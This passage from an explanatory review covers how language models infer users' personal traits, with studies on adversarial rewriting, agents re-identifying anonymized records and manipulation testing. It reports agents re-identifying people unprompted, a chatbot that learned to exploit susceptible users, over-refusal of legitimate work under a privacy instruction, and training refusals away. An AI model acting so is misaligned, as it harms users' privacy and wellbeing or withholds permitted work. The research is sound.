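The search requires the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, so Yan and colleagues could not apply it to leading closed models. They used only rewriting against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it lowered accuracy from roughly 70% to between 24% and 42%. An attacker can choose which model to use, and could also delete a strange string from the end of a post before analysing the post.

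The open model Qwen2.5 tended to answer even after starting to refuse. For this model, the researchers searched for strings that produced a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman, and accuracy fell from 57.5% to 10.3%. A wrong answer hides the user's real trait by replacing it with a false one, which could cause other problems if a company acted on it.

### Can people hide the clues themselves?

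All these tools assume that people know when they need them. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Beyond PII* with 240 American adults. Each participant read four short synthetic comments, and an LLM could infer one of eight traits from each comment. Participants recognized the trait as inferable 48% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from guessing. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% recognized all four traits, and 14% recognized none.

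The researchers then told participants which trait the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment. Their rewrites stopped an LLM from inferring the trait 28% of the time. ChatGPT's rewrites, made with the same information and a simple prompt, did so 50% of the time.

Most people changed the wording but left the clue in place. One comment mentioned the ghost at Munich's Residenz, a royal palace. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and ornate halls, from which a model could still infer Munich. A participant blocked the inference by calling it a local ghost story about an executed man. In a sample of 124 rewrites, making a detail vaguer or more general worked about twice as often as paraphrasing. The researchers had tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures for this sample, so it can be used to rank the strategies but not to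 estimate how often each would work in practice.

The profiling system that Khan and colleagues built for Reddit histories could help people decide which old posts to edit, because it links each guess to the posts behind it. It was nearly as accurate as the best method without such links, inferring 86.7% of traits correctly on synthetic profiles, compared with 88.7%. A user could run it on her own account and edit the posts it cites, though the rest of a long history may still reveal the trait. A profiler could also use the system to check guesses about her.

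### Refusal by the model

A developer could train a model to refuse requests to profile people, but current models refuse inconsistently. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests in a test in spring 2026. These requests covered much more than trait inference, and the researchers did not intend them to represent what people usually ask.

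*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested re-identification under controlled conditions. The researchers gave AI agents two small tables of invented people. One table was anonymized, and exactly one person appeared in both. In some tests, the user named a customer and asked the agent to find that person's anonymous record. In others, the user asked only for an ordinary analysis, such as whether people who review products also spend more. The researchers then repeated the tests with an added instruction to protect privacy.

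| Request and model | Person identified, without → with the instruction | Task score, without → with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Find a named customer, GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Find a named customer, Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |
| Ordinary analysis, GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| Ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |

Without the instruction, refusals stopped at most 15% of GPT-5's attempts to find a named customer and at most 2% of Claude's. Claude also usually identified the person when nobody had asked it to. The instruction prevented nearly all of this, but with it Claude also refused much legitimate work. Some of the requests had plausible purposes, such as checking whether a customer was posting fake reviews.

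Getting a model to refuse trait inference is probably harder than getting it to refuse to match an anonymous record to a named person. A matching request has a recognizable form, but Yan and colleagues point out that questions about a writer's age or income look harmless and do not trigger the refusals that models have learned. A privacy instruction also helps only if the person running the model chooses to include it. A persuader would leave it out, or download an open model and train the refusals away.

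Instructions are more useful against inferences that nobody requested. *DAIQ* (2025) reports that 18 LLMs often inferred demographic traits from questions that contained no evidence of them, usually defaulting to socially dominant groups. These guesses influenced the models' answers. Telling the models to abstain when they lacked evidence markedly reduced the guessing without further training.

### Assistants that reveal their users' traits

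In the InferPriv tests described earlier, AI assistants left clues to their users' traits in routine messages even when told to protect privacy. Huang and colleagues found that the instruction helped somewhat, with little loss in task performance. GPT-6.1 Sol met all of a task's stated requirements 94.8% of the time with the instruction and 95.1% without it. The instruction reduced how often another LLM could infer the trait within three guesses, from 40.8% of cases to 25.2%.

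More reasoning was at most a partial safeguard. Without the privacy instruction, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high reduced the share of cases in which it named the trait from 18.1% to 4.9%, but the share in which the other LLM's top guess was right fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%. With the instruction, extra effort made no consistent difference.

Many of the clues came from the assistant giving help the task did not require. An assistant can often give that help more discreetly, for example by asking whether a hotel room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine. Huang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing the assistant only the memories a task requires, having a separate model rewrite its message, or asking the user to approve any message that might reveal something sensitive.

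### Reading a model's picture of its user

Even when an LLM does not state a guess about its user, the guess may be present in the numbers it computes while reading a conversation. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found such information about age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a version of Llama 2. They used probes, small classifiers that read a trait from the model's internal state. If h is the list of numbers representing that state, a simple probe estimates

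P(trait | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant, both learned from conversations in which the user's trait is known. The weights define a direction in the model's internal state. Adding a multiple of that direction to h makes the model respond as if the user had more or less of the trait.

The researchers built a dashboard that showed the four estimates during a chat and let the user change them. In a small study, people liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control. If the model wrongly took a user for poorly educated, the user could correct the estimate without arguing with the model.

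A dashboard shows only the traits for which somebody has trained a probe. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, so its reading does not prove that a trait affected an answer. Changing a trait's setting and comparing the answers gives better evidence. Only someone with access to the model's internal state can do any of this, which for closed models usually means the developer. A developer could also use probes to find lonely or impulsive users.

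### Memory controls

Users can already delete what some chatbots remember about them, but deleting the name of a condition may do little to stop an LLM from inferring it. Huang and colleagues removed words such as "diabetes" from an assistant's memory but left related records, such as a list of insulin supplies. With the privacy instruction in place, the other LLM's top guess was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% before the removal. To stop the inference, the user would also have to delete the list of supplies, and the assistant could then no longer help with them.

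Deletion and opt-out settings have had exceptions too. According to Mireshghallah and Li, as of September 2025 ChatGPT's temporary chats could remain on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days, and a court order required the company to keep conversations that users had deleted. If a user who had opted out of training clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, the whole conversation could still be used for training.

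### Which inferences do people accept?

Some users might not want to block inference at all. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories and showed them the messages behind each one. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences. They rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average and were more often curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 found at least one inference uncomfortable.

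Comfort depended heavily on expectations. Average comfort was 1.74 for inferences that people found both surprising and intrusive, and 4.82 for those they found neither. Even among the 166 inferences that people considered accurate, they rated 23 as not useful for the system to know. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family.

Participants also rated how comfortable they were with different uses of the same inferences:

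| Who would use the inference | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to target advertisements | 2.58 |
| Outside services, to act on the user's behalf | 2.34 |

Monteiro and colleagues found that people wanted wrong inferences corrected but often wanted accurate ones kept and restricted, which supports limiting the use of inferences instead of inference itself. Even the nine participants with the greatest privacy concerns gave the platform an average rating of 3.56. But the evidence is narrow because 15 of the 18 participants used LLMs daily, people who fear profiling may not have volunteered to upload their histories, and none of the participants had been harmed by these inferences.

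### Restricting what a company does with a trait

A company can decide in advance which traits its systems may infer or use. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026) describes a system that a bank uses to infer customers' attributes from their purchases. An LLM interprets each pattern of transactions once, so the cost doesn't grow with the number of customers. The system's developers acknowledge that this has the same structure as an attack on privacy, and say they set the scope of the inferences when they design the system. A bank could exclude illness and distress. An auditor could also check a list of interpreted purchase patterns more easily than millions of guesses about customers.

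A rule against recording certain traits is weaker when a system learns from results. A model that selects advertisements to win clicks could learn to show loan advertisements to desperate people without storing "desperate" as a trait, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned which users to exploit. A company therefore has to check whom its system affects as well as which traits it records.

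An auditor can do this by recruiting enough vulnerable people. Suppose that, in the earlier loan example, the auditor compares 100 susceptible people who see the pitch, of whom 45% take the loan, with 100 who do not, of whom 5% do. The expected difference is 40 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( 0.05 × 0.95 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100 ) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 points. An audit of 200 people can thus reveal an effect that a test on thousands of ordinary customers would miss. But the auditor must first identify the susceptible people, either by asking volunteers about their finances or by inferring it. A company that could make no inferences about distress would find it harder to check whether its advertisements were harming distressed people.

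Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may not make it much less persuasive, since open persuasion worked well in the eight-week experiment described earlier. Disclosure still lets people leave the conversation or look for opposing arguments. It helps least when people have no other options, as with a borrower who urgently needs money.

### Testing for manipulation before release

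A developer can test for manipulation before release by giving a model the same request from simulated users who differ in one respect, such as how much they depend on the chatbot. If the model encourages only the dependent user to skip medication or buy something expensive, it is exploiting that user's dependence. Tests that average over all users would miss this, as standard tests did in Williams and colleagues' study when 2% of simulated users were susceptible. The comparison is easy to run, but simulated users may lack the weaknesses that matter in real users, so developers would also need to examine real outcomes after release.

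Three leading developers have put manipulation in different parts of their rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets the levels of dangerous capability that require extra safeguards. The manipulation level covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

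The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. The April 2025 version removed that category, and OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The 2025 Model Spec allowed models to write political arguments for a broad audience but not content tailored to manipulate particular individuals or demographic groups.

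Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but said the capability was not yet understood well enough for a commitment. Anthropic has instead addressed manipulation in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which tells the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases.

A capability threshold and a rule of conduct address different problems. Google DeepMind's threshold could lead it to protect a powerful model before anyone has misused it, but a chatbot that exploited 2% of its users might never reach a threshold for severe, large-scale harm. A rule of conduct covers those users from the start, but it helps them only if training makes the model follow the rule and tests can detect when it doesn't. OpenAI's rule on tailored political content comes closest to limiting the use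 of inferred traits. It would not stop a persuader from sending everyone the same strong message, which the experiments suggest is nearly as effective as tailoring.

### Limiting use or limiting inference

The strongest reason to limit how an inference is used, rather than the inference itself, is that helpful and harmful uses often rely on the same inference. Suppose a chatbot can detect a mental health crisis as accurately as the flag in the 2% example, finding 180 of 200 people in crisis but wrongly flagging 980 others. If it only asked flagged people how they were and mentioned a helpline, the false alarms would do little harm. A rule against using the inference for advertising would still let the chatbot help those 180 people, but a rule against inferring mental health would not.

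The same applies to less dramatic uses. A chatbot that explains a diagnosis has to judge how much the user already knows. A model that could not make guesses about its users would explain everything at one level, too hard for some and too simple for others.

One argument for restricting the inference itself is that its use is much harder to observe. If a company never makes an inference, it cannot sell it, leak it or hand it to a new owner with different plans. Once the company has made one, users have to trust that its advertising business has no access to what the part that offers help has inferred. They see only an advertisement or an answer, not what led to it. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues could judge the inferences because a research tool displayed them, which ordinary products rarely do.

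Inferences are also hard to observe, because an LLM can make one while writing a reply and leave no record of it. Outsiders can test how inferences are used, because the results reach people. An auditor can create two accounts that differ only in signs of distress and compare the advertisements and answers each receives. This works best with large platforms, which can also give auditors records of who saw what.

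Limits on inference make more sense than limits on use when the knowledge itself is dangerous and has little benefit. An employer has no good reason to infer which workers are gay or pregnant, and workers could rarely prove that the employer denied them a promotion because of such a guess. A mental health chatbot's inferences about a user are more helpful than dangerous, so it makes more sense to limit how they are used.

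Neither kind of limit does much to stop a persuader who runs a downloaded model on public posts, because no outsider sees the inference and the developer cannot withdraw the model. If the persuader then buys advertisements, the platform can refuse suspicious lists of recipients or check whether an advertisement reaches mostly vulnerable people. If the persuader writes to people directly, no one may be able to check.
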